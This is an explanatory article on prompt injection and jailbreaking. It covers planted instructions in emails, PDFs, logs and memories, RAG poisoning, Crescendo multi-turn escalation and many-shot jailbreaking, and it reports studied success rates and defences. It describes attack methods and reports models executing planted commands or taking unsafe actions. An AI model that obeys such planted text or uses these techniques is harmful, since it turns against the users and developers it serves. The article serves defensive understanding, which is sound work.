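# How adversarial prompts in documents, chatbots and API inputs override a model's guardrails

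## What does it mean to override a model's guardrails through its input?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text. The companies that train these models and the businesses that build products on them set rules for what the output may contain and what the product may do. Overriding a model's guardrails through its input means writing text that gets the model to break those rules. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will process it, not a stolen password or a bug in the surrounding software. The text can go in the chat box, or in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

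### What goes into the model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and turns each into a number. The context window is all the text the model can take into account when producing its next output.

A product built on a model fills the model's context window with material from several parties. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, such as "Answer only questions about this airline's flights, and never promise a refund." The user's messages and the model's replies follow. Each message has a role, such as system, user or tool, and a chat template joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, adding a few extra tokens to mark where each begins. Only those extra tokens distinguish the developer's words from a stranger's in the text the model receives.

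Many products also give the model tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to search the web or open a mailbox. Ordinary software carries it out and puts the result back into the context window. A model that acts through tools is an agent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent more strictly as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out series of actions towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

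*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request, and it may fetch passages from a document store or reason about the next step. It then writes a tool call, the software runs the call and adds the result to the context window, and the loop starts again. The paper treats system and user prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and stored documents and training data as something in between. These labels suit a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it, better than a public chatbot, whose user may be the attacker.

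### Guardrails inside the model and outside it

Some guardrails are part of the model's own behaviour. Safety training makes the model strongly inclined to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules, but it does not create a rule that software enforces. The system prompt depends on the same training, because the model follows written instructions only to the extent that it has been trained to.

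Other guardrails sit outside the model. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks any it flags as harmful or adversarial. Simpler guardrails can be plain code, such as a rule that holds every outgoing email until the owner approves it. In *New prompt injection papers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a chart in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere sorted published defences by method. Some defences reword the prompt, some retrain the model, some add a filtering model, and some depend on a secret that the attacker does not know.

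The division matters because an attacker may have to beat both kinds of guardrail at once, with text that sways the model and still looks harmless to the filter. Wording can affect a guard model, particularly one that is itself a language model, but not code that waits for a click. In September 2022, an experimenter named Marco Buono wrote an input that gave orders both to a translation model and to the model checking for attacks. The checker reported no attack.

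### An inbox with one hostile email

In November 2023, Willison explained the danger with an imagined assistant named Marvin. Marvin's owner asks it to summarize the five latest emails. One of them contains text instructing Marvin to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address and then delete the messages.

The owner wanted to know what was going on in the inbox, while the sender of one email wanted the owner's mail. Marvin's developer wanted a product that does what its owner asks, and presumably wrote a system prompt saying so. The model received a single run of tokens containing the system prompt, the owner's request, and a tool result with five emails, one of which gave an order. If the model then calls the forwarding tool, the mail goes out. The software behind the tool receives the same call it would have received if the owner had asked for the mail to be forwarded.

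Safety training may offer little help here because forwarding email is an ordinary task for an assistant, and the owner might ask for it tomorrow. The instruction is an attack only because of where it came from. Models are very bad at keeping track of where instructions come from, and the reasons lie in how developers build and train them.

The damage depends on what Marvin can do. Even if Marvin can't send mail, the hostile message could spoil the summary. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) list false summaries of other people's emails among the threats they foresee. They also point out that the message could spread like a worm if the assistant can send mail, since it would both read incoming mail and write outgoing mail.

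### Jailbreak, direct injection, indirect injection

Marvin's email is an indirect prompt injection. There are two similar kinds of attack, and the quickest way to tell the three apart is to ask who wrote the text, whose rules it breaks and who is harmed.

| | Who writes the text | Whose rules it breaks | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Those of the company that trained the model | People outside the conversation, if the user acts on the output |
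| Direct prompt injection | The user | Those of the product's developer, set out in the system prompt | The product's developer |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, in content the model reads for someone else | The user's request and the developer's instructions | The user |

The person who enters the text did not always write it. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a web page slips instructions into a passage that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. This belongs with the indirect attacks because the words and purpose were the attacker's, even though the user entered the text.

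One input can also be both a direct injection and a jailbreak. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to answer any tweet about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat gibberish, disclose its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. Their tweets were direct injections, since they displaced the job the startup had given the bot. The tweet that produced the threat was arguably a jailbreak as well, to the extent that OpenAI had trained the model not to make threats.

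### Where usage differs

Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, reproduced in the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection attacks an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. He argued that there is no prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text have been combined. By that test, persuading a model with no system prompt to give a forbidden answer is jailbreaking but not prompt injection.

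OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software risks many security teams work from, defines prompt injection broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection", and its direct category includes users who cause odd behaviour by accident. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description tied the term closely to jailbreaks, and the 2025 version separated direct from indirect techniques more clearly. Greshake and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to attacks that get round content restrictions, which count as jailbreaking under the narrow definitions.

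Others use the term more narrowly than Willison does. When OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote about the company's new browser in October 2025, he described prompt injection only as instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails and other sources, which leaves out the direct form. Wang and colleagues keep both forms, exclude jailbreak papers from their count, and add a supply-chain category for attacks that arrive through training data or a document store. Some attacks in that category, such as a poisoned document in a company's search index, also fit the indirect definition.

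Schulhoff (2024) recalls in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had always treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until an exchange on X persuaded him that they are separate problems.

The narrow definitions are more useful for choosing a fix. Even OWASP, which groups prompt injection and jailbreaking under one heading, recommends safeguards in system prompts and input handling against injection, and continual updates to the model's training against jailbreaks. Training the model to refuse better would have done little to protect Marvin's owner. The loose usage also makes published figures hard to compare, because a test of "prompt injection" may contain hostile emails, users asking for forbidden recipes, or both.

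### How the attack got its name

The weakness was known before it had a settled name. Preamble, an AI security company, says it found the problem in GPT-3 during classification tasks and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It later published its account as *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

Public attention came in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted an example on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to disregard the model's directions and give a taunt as the translation, and the model produced the taunt. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must carry on translating, but the model still produced the taunt. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, 12 September, in *Prompt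 injection attacks against GPT-3*.

Willison took the term "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a careless programmer inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, a visitor can type code instead of a name and make the database delete its records. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate slots, and that attacks placed in the data slot still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought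 the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, one of the early academic studies of the problem, published in November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) built a tool that assembles attack prompts from interchangeable parts and tested it on GPT-3. They distinguished two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a phrase of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its intended task. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it reveal the developer's instructions. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still sorted attackers' objectives into those two categories.

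Until then, the attacker was nearly always the person typing the prompt. In February 2023, just as companies were connecting chatbots to search engines, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could leave instructions in material the model was likely to retrieve, and so affect other people's sessions without direct access to them. Willison credits them with the term "indirect prompt injection". They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running unknown code. The comparison fits agents well, because a sentence on a web page can lead an agent to run a command on someone's computer.

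### Success rates and threat models

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt does, and the two figures can differ widely.

An attack's success rate applies only to a particular model and goal. In early experiments on GPT-3 models that have long since been retired, Perez and Ribeiro used 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and reached success rates of 58.6% for goal hijacking and 23.6% for prompt leaking. Hijacking succeeded 70% of the time when the target phrase was harmless, and only 13.8% of the time on the smallest model. For leaking, a change of wording alone raised the rate from 2.9% to 23.6%.

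If each attempt at leaking had an independent 23.6% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 93% of the time (1 − 0.764¹⁰). But attempts may not be independent. The weakest wording scored 2.9% with a reported spread of zero, which is the result you would get if the same one of 35 applications leaked on every run. If so, repeating that wording against the other 34 would not have helped the attacker, though rewriting it after each failure might have.

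A success rate means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can see, change and retry. At one extreme, an attacker with white-box access has the model's internal parameters and can compute which tokens push it towards the desired output. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, or perhaps only whether the attack worked. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 9 assumed white-box access and 28 black-box.

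Attackers also differ in how much of the input they control. A chatbot's user controls whole messages, while Marvin's attacker controls only one email out of five and cannot choose the owner's request or the surrounding messages.

A chat user can retry an attack many times and read every reply, while the sender of an email may get only one chance and never learn the result, unless they have a copy of the same assistant to practise on. Retrying with feedback lets an attacker revise the attack against a particular model or defence. Such adaptive attacks are much harder to withstand than a fixed list of known attacks. Most of the defences in the chart that Willison reproduced originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but nearly all of those rates rose sharply once researchers let the attacks adapt.

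## How do planted instructions reach a model through documents?

A company that wants a model to answer questions from the company's files usually builds a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. The system searches a document store for passages that match the user's question and puts the best matches into the model's context window. Anyone who can get a file into the store may therefore be able to get text into the context window, although the text has to survive several processing steps first.

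Suppose a pump supplier emails a PDF brochure to a manufacturer, and an employee adds it to the knowledge base that the company's purchasing assistant uses. A paragraph in the brochure, written in white text on a white background, instructs AI systems to present this supplier as already approved. A few weeks later, a buyer asks the assistant which pump supplier to use.

### From upload to prompt

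The supplier doesn't need an account on the manufacturer's systems, because an employee uploaded the brochure. Outsiders can reach some stores more directly. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out that if a store collects text from Wikipedia or other websites, an attacker could edit Wikipedia pages or put up a website. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The manufacturer could stop the brochure at this step by reviewing outside files before adding them, or could at least record where each file came from.

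Next, a program extracts plain text from the PDF. The supplier's white paragraph must be in a form that the extractor keeps. Most tricks for hiding text from people depend on this step.

The software then splits the text into chunks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confundo* that developers set a maximum chunk size and usually tune it for answer quality on a small set of test questions. The supplier doesn't know the chunk size or where the cuts will fall. A cut through the white paragraph leaves only part of the instruction in each chunk, while a very large chunk may bury the instruction among pump specifications. Splitting therefore breaks some attacks, although developers don't do it for security.

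Each chunk gets an entry in an index. The entry may hold word counts, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning), or both. Neither records who wrote the chunk or whether it is true, so a developer who wants to filter by source has to store the source separately.

When the buyer asks about pumps, a retriever scores each chunk by how closely it matches the question and picks the top few. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate and keeps the most useful ones. The supplier controls the wording of one brochure, but not the buyer's question or the other documents about pumps. A rule that excludes suppliers' own marketing from searches about approved suppliers would block the planted text at this stage, however well it matched the question.

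Finally, the software pastes the surviving chunks into a prompt beside the buyer's question. The white paragraph now looks like every other passage, because extraction removed its colour. A guard model could still scan it, or the developer could label the passages as untrusted. After that, the outcome depends on how the model treats the text.

### Why a person and a model see different documents

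A PDF stores a page as commands that draw characters at set positions in a given font, size and colour. A PDF viewer carries out these commands, but many text extractors only collect the characters, so white text, tiny text and text underneath a picture come out looking like the rest of the page. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) mentions news reports that some researchers put white or very small text addressed to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

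Files also contain text that few readers see. A PDF can include a title and keywords in its metadata, comments in the margin, and alternative text that describes images to people using screen readers. The model receives this text only if the software that extracts text from the file includes it.

Web pages have the same problem. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's article for the security company Forcepoint, describes a browser tool that downloads a page and passes it to an extractor, a separate program that produces plain text for the model. The sample code uses a common Python library that ignores the page's styling, so it returns hidden blocks along with visible ones. That library would leave out alternative text, which sits inside an image's tag, but another extractor might keep it to help the model understand the pictures. The only way to know what the model reads is to check the extractor's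 output.

Some Unicode characters have no visible shape, but software still passes them along as text. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) lists these invisible characters among the methods that researchers have used to make RAG attacks harder to notice. A developer can strip most of them, but this takes some care because a few have legitimate uses in emoji and certain scripts.

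A stricter approach is to turn each page into an image and run character recognition on it, so that the model reads roughly what a person would see. This takes more processing and can garble tables. It also doesn't stop instructions planted in visible text, and an attacker may not need to hide a paragraph on page 40 of a manual, where few people would notice it.

### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

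Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack tries to make the system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. They set out two conditions for a planted passage. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must be among the *k* passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's embedding. Under the generation condition, the model must give the false answer when it has the passage as context.

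The two conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts. The first, about 30 words long, supports the false answer. They had a language model write it, and try again if the text didn't produce the false answer when it was the only context. The second part makes the passage resemble the question. An attacker with access to the retriever can optimise this part mathematically, but repeating the question worked about as well.

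The researchers tested 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. For the Natural Questions dataset, the store held 2,681,468 ordinary texts from Wikipedia, mostly a few sentences each. They added five planted texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each answer. The attack success rate below is the share of target questions for which Google's PaLM 2 gave a response containing the false answer.

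| What the planted texts contained | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer to the question | 73% | 62% |
| The question and a false passage | 96% | 97% |

The most successful texts contained false information rather than instructions, and the model answered from the documents, as its developer wanted. A filter that looks for commands would miss these texts. The white paragraph in the brochure would be easier to catch than an ordinary sentence in the same place claiming that the manufacturer approved this supplier in March.

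The 97% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. With five planted texts and five places for retrieved texts, almost nothing in the prompt contradicted the false answer. The models tested are also old now. The success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92% when the researchers checked its answers by hand instead of searching them for the false answer. On another dataset, HotpotQA, false passages succeeded every time without the added question, so the part that aids retrieval isn't always necessary.

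Two later papers limit the attacker to one planted text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports better results than existing attacks, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests four models and four retrievers. This limit is closer to the supplier's situation, since one brochure has to compete with whatever else the manufacturer has on file.

Real document processing also weakens many published attacks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives splitting into chunks, by dividing the score of its best chunk by the score of the whole document. At their smallest chunk size, 128, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.319, and every document fell below 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably kept a chunk. At chunk size 512, the median was about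 0.7.

These figures measure the match with the question, not how often the answer changed. They must also depend on how the attacker lays out the document. The original PoisonedRAG texts were short enough to fit in one chunk, though a cut could still split them.

Attackers can also plan for splitting. Nie and colleagues optimised their documents across many chunk sizes so that each piece made sense by itself, and their median at size 128 was 0.807. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted passages, rewarding it for text that survived splitting and still worked when the question was reworded. Slight rewording could halve the effect of earlier attacks. Under realistic conditions, their passages were up to 1.68 times as effective as those of specialised attacks at producing false answers, and up to six times as effective at biasing opinions. The attacker doesn't need to query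 the target system or know which retriever or model it uses. A developer who sees an old attack fail may therefore be wrong to conclude that the system is safe.

### Web pages, messages, code, logs and images

Anyone can publish a web page containing instructions that an assistant might read when it searches the web. The attacker has to get the assistant to open the page, which usually means making it rank well for a likely search. An attacker who owns the site can also change the page after someone has checked it.

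Attackers can target a particular user more easily by email, because an assistant like Marvin reads new mail without having to search for it. Replies often quote earlier messages, so planted text can reappear in emails from people the user trusts. Calendar invitations can also carry planted text, because the sender writes the title and description. A repeating event can show the assistant the same text every week.

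Code repositories legitimately contain a lot of text that tells programmers what to do, such as setup guides and comments. On many public projects, anyone can also open an issue asking for a change. A coding agent reads this text and can often run commands on the programmer's machine. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) cites an earlier study in which instructions planted in files succeeded against coding agents in up to 84% of cases. Instructions can also be planted in the descriptions of an agent's tools.

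Logs are a less obvious way for planted instructions to reach a model. When a user's input makes an application fail, the error message often includes the input, and the application writes the message to its log. Any user who can cause such an error can therefore write to a file that normally only engineers, and now their AI agents, read.

Shah tested planted instructions on eight models acting as debugging agents. The 32 attack cases placed commands in logs and similar records, often presented as official repair steps. Each model saw every case five times, and the software intercepted the model's commands instead of running them. When the system prompt allowed the agent to fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in just over half, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt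 told the agent not to carry out fixes, Llama's rate was still 30%, while the others' rates were below 2%.

Shah also included ten logs with no attack in them. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with these harmless logs, so part of its high score probably comes from a tendency to run whatever commands it reads. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands of some kind in 18% of harmless trials and 15.6% of attack trials, so there is no sign that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. Microsoft's commercial filter flagged one of the 32 cases and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same text once Shah removed the log formatting.

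Many current models take in images directly, so words in a photo or screenshot never pass through a text extractor, and a filter that only checks text will miss them. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots doesn't receive white text on a white page, but it does receive the advertisements, pop-ups and comments that a person would skip over. Liu and colleagues point to VPI-Bench, a separate set of tests for visual attacks on such agents.

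### What happens in long documents

Many tests of prompt injection use inputs of at most a few hundred tokens, while a research paper can exceed 10,000. LongPIBench covers four tasks with long inputs. The attacker wants a high rating when the model reviews a paper, a place on the shortlist when it screens résumés, approval for a code change when it reviews code, and a link in the summary when it summarises an email thread. Liu and colleagues built 100 synthetic documents for each task and also tested real ones. The attack success rate is the share of documents containing an attack that produced the result the attacker wanted.

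In most of the tests, a single planted paragraph influenced the model even among thousands of words. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, text claiming to come from someone in charge succeeded on every paper and résumé, 87% of code reviews and 70% of email threads. GPT-5.6, a far newer model, averaged 61% over the four tasks, compared with 8% when the documents contained no attack.

Liu and colleagues then kept the paper-review attack fixed and varied how much of the paper surrounded it. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with only the abstract and 98% with the full paper. The increase was much larger when a defence was used. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the Llama model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 0% to 78%. Against PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete the planted text, it rose from 13% to 45%.

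Oddly, those last full-paper results are identical to the paper's averages over all four tasks, while its results for paper review alone are 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B and 56% for PromptLocate. Both defences do worse on longer text by either set of figures, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The cause is uncertain too. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra text may dilute the signal a defence relies on, or that the position of the planted text changes its influence. Position matters in some tasks. In code review, the attack succeeded 53% of the time when the planted text was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last. In résumés, it always succeeded.

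Detectors performed poorly on the same documents. DataSentinel flagged every clean paper as an attack, while another detector missed every attack. PIShield flagged no clean documents but missed between 13% and 85% of attacks, depending on the task. Checking a document in smaller pieces caught more attacks but also produced more false alarms.

### When the approval is in the file

The brochure's hidden paragraph claims that the manufacturer has already approved the supplier. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of claim on agents that help run computer networks. Each agent received a genuine task along with a ticket, log or chat message, and chose one tool to use. In the attack cases, the ticket, log or message contained an instruction to take an unsafe action, usually changing the network's configuration. Half of these cases used blunt commands, and half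 used more plausible claims, such as a manager's approval or an urgent notice from a vendor.

The researchers ran 80 attack cases on each of three small open models, using tools that had no real effects. Without a defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 67.5% of the blunt cases, 97.5% of the plausible ones, and 82.5% overall. Warning the model that the file was untrusted reduced the overall rate to about 26%. Asking the same model to check the proposed action, without showing it the file, reduced it to 10%. Blocking all configuration changes reduced it to 5% but also stopped every legitimate change.

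The most effective defence used ordinary code to check each configuration change against the company's own change record before it was made, comparing the tool, device, exact change and time window with the agent's request. None of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, and all the legitimate changes went through. The lack of unsafe actions isn't surprising, since the attacks had no matching records and the test assumed that attackers couldn't alter the records. The models themselves were no harder to mislead, since the code blocked 82.5% of their proposals, the same as the rate of unsafe actions without a defence.

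The purchasing assistant could likewise take a supplier's status from the company's purchasing records, so that a sentence in a brochure couldn't change it. This check is much harder to build for questions that can't be settled from an official record, such as which pump is quieter.

### When the assistant remembers what it read

Many assistants now save notes about a user's preferences and past work and use them in later conversations. If planted text gets into those notes, it can take effect long after the assistant read the document it came from.

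In Forcepoint's example, an attacker targets a travel assistant by publishing a page of travel advice that is likely to appear in a search. Hidden text near the bottom names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings and includes an instruction to remember it. When the assistant opens the page during an ordinary task, the extractor keeps the hidden text, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company. By then nothing in the conversation links the recommendation to the page, and taking the page down wouldn't remove the saved claim.

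Faizan calls the published demonstration a concept, and its code contains no language model. A short script searches the page for phrases that match the planted text, saves them to a file, and repeats them when the user asks about travel. This shows how the text could get from the page into memory and then into an answer, but it does not measure how often a real assistant would save such a claim or act on it. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* presented the work as research showing that memory poisoning can dupe AI agents, which is more than the demonstration shows.

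Microsoft (2026) reported numerous attempts on the public web to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. Chu describes MINJA, a 2025 attack that uses only queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory and succeeds in planting them 98.2% of the time. To do harm, an entry still has to come up in a later task and change what the agent does, much like a planted passage in a RAG system.

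As a defence, Forcepoint proposes saving each memory with its source and whether the user confirmed it. Software would then hold back risky entries, such as a new payment contact from an unknown website or a claim that contradicts an earlier memory. It is hard to say how well this works with real assistants. In a survey of research up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks that persist across sessions.

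## What can be attempted through a chat window or an API?

In a chat window, the attacker is usually the user rather than an outsider. The user wants the model either to give an answer it was trained to withhold for safety reasons or to ignore the product developer's instructions.

A chat window gives the user control over only part of the model's input. Suppose an airline's chatbot has a system prompt that limits it to questions about flights. A customer can write messages in the user role, but can't change the system prompt or write the chatbot's replies. The customer can still influence those replies, which stay in the context window and affect what the model writes next.

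### Escalating over many turns

An attack called Crescendo relies on the model's own replies. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe a conversation that opens with a harmless general question on a subject related to the forbidden request. In each later message, the user picks out something from the model's last reply and asks for a little more. The user may never have to state the forbidden request, because the details are already in the model's replies and the user can refer to them with a phrase like "the second one". As a result, a filter that checks each user message separately has little to flag.

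The researchers studied why this works on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose a mild target, a paragraph containing a particular swear word, and got the model to write it with three questions. The first asked broadly about the history of swearing, the second narrowed to one word, and the third asked the model to use that word but referred to it only as "it". Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I" and an agreement with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those opening words to measure how likely the model was to refuse or comply.

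The second question had a 36.2% chance of success when asked alone and a 99.99% chance after the first question. The third question succeeded 99.9% of the time after the other two, but only 17.3% of the time without the first. When the third question named the word instead of saying "it", the rate fell below 1%, even after both earlier questions.

They also cut the model's last reply down to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The chance of agreement rose as the text returned, even when they left out the most influential sentence. The only sentence that didn't raise it was a reminder that the word was controversial. The results cover one old model and one swear word, and the first word of an answer only roughly predicts the rest. Still, the results suggest that the accumulated text matters more than any single step.

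Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack. GPT-4 wrote each new question based on the target's last reply, for up to ten rounds. If the target refused, the tool deleted the refused question from the conversation and tried another wording. People can do much the same by hand, since the ChatGPT and Gemini websites let users edit a message and send it again, which removes the refusal from the model's context. Chat users can therefore sometimes choose which of the model's replies stay in the conversation, even though they can't write those replies.

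In ten attempts at each of 50 harmful tasks, the tool succeeded 56.2% of the time against GPT-4 and 82.6% of the time against Google's Gemini Pro. It succeeded at least once on 49 of the tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Gemini Pro. Both models are long out of date. GPT-4 also judged whether each attempt succeeded. It sometimes found that an answer completed the task but didn't count it as a success because the content broke safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to catch these mistakes.

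Some defences that work on single messages don't work in long conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. The multi-turn attack Crescendo got past this defence. Automated scoring didn't always match the paper's definition of a jailbreak, so the researchers ran by hand the five attacks they studied closely.

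Researchers still use Crescendo as a test. *PsychoPass* (2026) allows it eight turns and two retractions of a refused question, while the circuit-breaker study allowed ten of each. Two success rates for Crescendo may therefore reflect quite different limits on the attacker.

The attack also requires the model to retain earlier turns of the conversation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that models that keep no history, or have short context windows, are more resistant to it. The airline could clear its chatbot's history after a few turns, but customers would then have to repeat their booking details.

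### Hundreds of examples in one message

A user can also try to shift the model's behaviour with a single very long message. In many-shot jailbreaking, the message contains a script of invented exchanges in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. Anil et al. (2024) found in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that this worked on the most widely used closed models of the time.

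The attack needs many examples in the prompt, so it became practical as context windows grew. Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), gives a typical window size of about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and 1,000,000 for some models by April 2024. The paper itself, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack on Claude 2.0 didn't work at all with five examples and worked consistently with 256.

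Anthropic's explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word. If it lists harmful questions with helpful answers, the model tends to answer the next harmful question too.

The effect follows a power law. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer, and *n* the number of examples. The researchers measured −log *p*, which is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. They found that it is roughly *C*/*n*^α, where *C* and α are constants for a given model and task. Each time the attacker quadruples the number of examples, −log *p* shrinks by about the same factor, 4^α.

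Suppose α is 0.5 and the harmful answer has a probability of 1.8% after 16 examples (these numbers are made up). The probability would be about 14% after 64 examples, 37% after 256 and 61% after 1,024. Performance on ordinary tasks, such as answering trivia questions, improves along similar curves as examples are added, which supports Anthropic's explanation. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) finds the same kind of curve on Llama 3.1 8B and notes that such curves can predict how a model would respond if its context window could hold more examples.

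The attack often needed fewer examples on larger models, perhaps because they are better at in-context learning. Training the model to refuse such prompts meant the attacker needed more examples, but the attack still eventually worked, as you would expect if the training raised *C* and left α much the same. Anthropic had more success with methods that classify and modify the prompt before the model receives it. One of these cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. A shorter context window would stop the attack completely, but it would also stop people from using long documents.

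When Russinovich and colleagues compared many-shot jailbreaking with Crescendo, 128 examples and the task came to about 33,000 tokens, four times what the standard GPT-4 could take. They switched to a version with a larger window and cut the number of examples to 100. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded at least once on 43 of the 50 tasks, and Crescendo on 49. The comparison may be unfair to many-shot jailbreaking, because they couldn't generate suitable examples as the original researchers had and took them from another dataset.

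### How recent models do in long conversations

AI companies now test for gradual escalation before they release a model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, policy experts at Anthropic wrote descriptions of a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model played that user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results for single messages and for whole conversations, both tested without the extra monitoring that the company uses in its products.

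| Subject | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Election integrity | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The first column of figures shows the share of harmful or risky messages that got a harmless response. The other two show the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Escalation may not account for the whole drop, because a conversation has more points at which the model can fail and is scored differently.

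A model can also fail without being attacked. In the suicide and self-harm tests, the simulated user may be someone in distress, and the faults Anthropic describes include long-winded replies and speculation about diagnoses. The election tests are closer to Crescendo, with 12 scenarios in which the user asks for progressively more. Each is run ten times with different personas and conversation lengths. In the child safety tests, the model accepted harmless explanations for requests too readily, especially over several turns, though it refused once bad intent became clearer.

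In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well in these conversations as Mythos 5. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%, but these percentages don't separate long conversations from single messages. OpenAI also says its safeguards now make better use of context from other conversations, which should help when an attacker spreads a task over several chats.

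### When the user is the victim

Users sometimes send text that someone else wrote. When a user pastes a passage containing instructions that a web page added, the model receives those instructions in the user role, as if they were the user's own request. Any protection against untrusted web pages won't apply, because the application never fetched a page.

A link can have the same effect, because some chat services accept web addresses that contain a message. Clicking the link opens a new chat with the message already in the box, and the service may send it automatically. A website could put such a link behind a button for summarising an article, and add a second request that the visitor doesn't see. That request then runs in the visitor's account, with access to any mailbox, files and saved memories connected to it.

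The service can at least show the full message and wait for the user to press send. This works better for a short question than for a pasted report, which few people will reread.

### What an API adds

An application programming interface, or API, lets software send requests to a model directly. A typical request contains a system prompt, a list of messages labelled with roles, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. Whoever sends the request, known as the caller, writes all of it. The airline's customers normally aren't callers, but anyone who opens a developer account or steals the airline's access key can be one, just as the airline is. What a request may contain varies by provider and model, so developers need to check the current documentation for the model they use.

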